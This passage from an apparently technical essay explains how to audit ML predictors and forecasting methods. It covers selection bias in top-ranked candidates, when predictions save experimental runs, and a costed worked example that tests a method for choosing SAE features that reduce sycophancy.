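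Ma and Zhao trained two linear predictors by the same recipe to choose settings for a classifier. They had already run all 576 settings, so they could check the predictions against actual results. One predictor badly overrated 24.7% of settings and the other 25.2%, so testing them on a random sample of settings couldn't have distinguished them. But when Ma and Zhao took the setting each predictor rated highest among 1,000 random draws, it was never an overrated one for one predictor and always an overrated one for the other.

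They propose to solve this by auditing the predictor's choices. The developer draws a pool of candidates, lets the predictor choose one, runs only that one, and repeats this with new pools. After about 300 rounds without a failure, the developer can be 95% confident that the predictor's choice fails less than 1% of the time. To get the same assurance from a random sample when N is 100, the developer would need about 30,000 runs to show that p is below 0.01%.

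Ma and Zhao compared the two kinds of check on 432 predictors, covering the classifier settings, another set of training settings, and 15,625 designs for image-recognition networks. They measured how far each predictor's choices fell short of the best candidate in the pool. R² had a rank correlation of 0.33 to 0.80 with this shortfall, depending on the task and the training data. The correlation was 0.80 to 0.94 for an audit of 120 rounds, which recorded how often a new candidate drawn at random clearly beat the predictor's choice. Ma and Zhao acknowledge that the audit does well partly because it measures nearly the same thing as the shortfall.

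Margins of error have the same weakness. Ma and Zhao used 120 random candidates to set a lower limit that the true value should fall below only 20% of the time. The true value fell below that limit 12% to 23% of the time for new random candidates, but up to 99% of the time for the candidates the predictor ranked highest.

### When predictions save runs

Suppose a developer wants to certify which setting on a fixed list is best, and the result for one setting gives no information about the others. Ma and Zhao prove that predictions can't reduce the number of runs this takes. The developer has to run every setting, because one that hasn't been run could still be the best, however low its predicted result.

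This doesn't contradict the case for screening, which usually finds a good candidate but not the very best. Proving that a candidate is nearly the best takes far more runs than finding a good one. On a list of 1,152 training settings, Ma and Zhao's search used 340 runs to recommend a setting, while certifying one as nearly the best, with noisy results, took an average of 480,555 runs. Real settings are often related, as neighbouring steering strengths are, and how many runs predictions can save in that case is an open question.

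Predictions can greatly reduce the number of runs needed when new candidates are easy to generate and the developer only wants one that is good enough. For instance, an AI model can write thousands of system prompts, and any that reduces sycophancy enough will do. If the target is a candidate in the top 1%, picking at random takes 100 runs per success on average. On the image-network benchmark, the candidate that a predictor ranked highest out of 100 was in the top 1% about a quarter of the time, so a success took about four runs, a 25-fold reduction.

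The figure leaves out 200 runs to train the predictor and 120 to audit it. With those included, the cost per success is

1/0.253 + 320/T

runs, where T is the number of successful designs the developer wants. The saving is then 6-fold for 25 designs, 14-fold for 100 and 23-fold for 1,000. For three designs or fewer, random picks take fewer runs. The comparison is also with purely random picks, and a cleverer search without a predictor would narrow the gap.

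In the 120-run audit, the developer runs the candidate the predictor ranks highest in each of 120 pools and takes the twelfth-lowest result as a floor. With 95% confidence, at most 20% of later top-ranked candidates will fall below that floor. In Ma and Zhao's tests, 3% to 10% did. The guarantee holds for any predictor, because a bad predictor gets a low floor.

Ma and Zhao also prove that checking whether a predictor got a particular comparison right takes about as many noisy runs as making the comparison directly. An audit of this kind is therefore worthwhile only if the developer will use the same predictor for many choices, and it doesn't help with a single pretraining run.

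### Testing a method step by step

Suppose a developer plans to search thousands of SAE features for ones that reduce sycophancy. People grade the answers, so each run costs $50. A forecasting method estimates the probability that each feature will work, and the developer wants to test the method on 200 features before relying on it.

The developer should first specify the decision that the forecasts will inform. Here, the developer will use the method to choose which tenth of the features to run, and a feature works if it cuts sycophantic answers by at least ten percentage points without lowering maths accuracy by more than one point. A method can suit one decision but not another. For example, d′ picks layers well but ranks behaviours poorly in free text.

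The next step is to compare the method with a simple baseline. In this case, a language model could pick 20 features from their written labels alone. In *TasteVal*, predicting the best score so far was a harder baseline to beat than repeating the last score. Another option, from research on simulated clinical trials, is to hide the intervention. *Does Your Trial Simulator Know What the Drug Does?* (2026) trains a second copy of the simulator on the same trials without showing it which treatment the patients received. If the second copy forecasts equally well, the original's accuracy doesn't come from knowing about the treatment. Li and colleagues' predictor for edits to activations would have done badly on such a test, since it was almost as accurate without seeing the new activation.

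The developer then writes down every forecast before running anything, because a vague forecast is too easy to remember as a correct one. Each pretraining run or release that will happen anyway can then test a written forecast without an extra run. The forecasts must stay separate from the results. Ma and Zhao construct a search that records predictions as if they were measurements, and it certifies the worse of two candidates without a single run.

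Now the developer runs everything that either the method or the baseline picked, plus a random sample of the rest. Suppose these are the results:

| Picked by | Features | Run | Worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 12 | 12 | 4 |
| The method only | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| The baseline only | 8 | 8 | 1 |
| Neither | 172 | 30 | 3 |

Ten of the method's 20 picks worked, compared with five of the baseline's. Where the two disagreed, the method was right six times and the baseline once. If they were equally good, a gap this large would occur about 4% of the time, so the method is probably better than the baseline.

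Running rejected features shows how much the method misses. The method had picked ten of the 14 features that worked when run, which suggests an s of 71%. But the developer ran only 30 of the 172 features that neither had picked. If a tenth of those 172 work, as in the sample, about 17 do, which brings the total to 28 and lowers s to about 35%. Because the sample is so small, s could be anywhere from 18% to 68%. Without the 30 extra runs, the developer would have had almost no idea how many working features the method missed.

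Calibration is separate from ranking. Suppose the method had given each of its 20 picks a 70% chance of working, but only half of them worked. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure), so lower is better. The method would score 0.29 on these picks, while a forecast of 50% would score 0.25. The error can also change which runs seem worthwhile. If a working feature is worth $90 and a run costs $50, a 70% chance of success justifies the run because its expected value is $63. At 50%, the expected value is only $45, which is less than the run costs.

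A method can rank well and still need this correction. After training, Qwen3.5-397B ranked the hint questions much better than before, but it answered yes for only 11% of the opinions that had changed its answer, and for none of the others. A developer who took its answers literally would have missed most of the effects, but could have caught more by lowering the threshold.

In the example, the measured rates are more useful than the method's own probabilities. A feature the method picks has a 50% chance of working, and one it rejects has about a 10% chance. At $50 a run, the picks are worth running if a working feature is worth more than $100, and the rejected features only if it is worth more than about $500. Without the method, every feature would have a 14% chance, so running any of them would be worthwhile only above about $350. The method therefore changes what the developer should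 do when a working feature is worth between $100 and $500.

The 38 runs beyond the method's picks cost $1,900 and found four more working features. If each feature is worth $300, the test had a net cost of $700. At that value, running the method's picks gains an average of $10 per candidate over running nothing, so the test pays for itself after another 70 candidates.

These rates apply to one model, one method and one source of candidates. When Ma and Zhao gradually mixed weaker designs into the candidates, the old floor first failed its guarantee after about a fifth of the mix had changed. A new audit of 120 runs restored the guarantee in all 48 cases. Training a model to predict its own behavior can also make the training data out of date, since the data describes the model before training. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* therefore also kept training the model to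 imitate its original answers.

After an update, the developer can start with a smaller check of ten runs. If the method's picks still work half the time, two or fewer of the runs would succeed only about 5% of the time, so a result that poor would be a good reason to spend another $2,900 on the full test.
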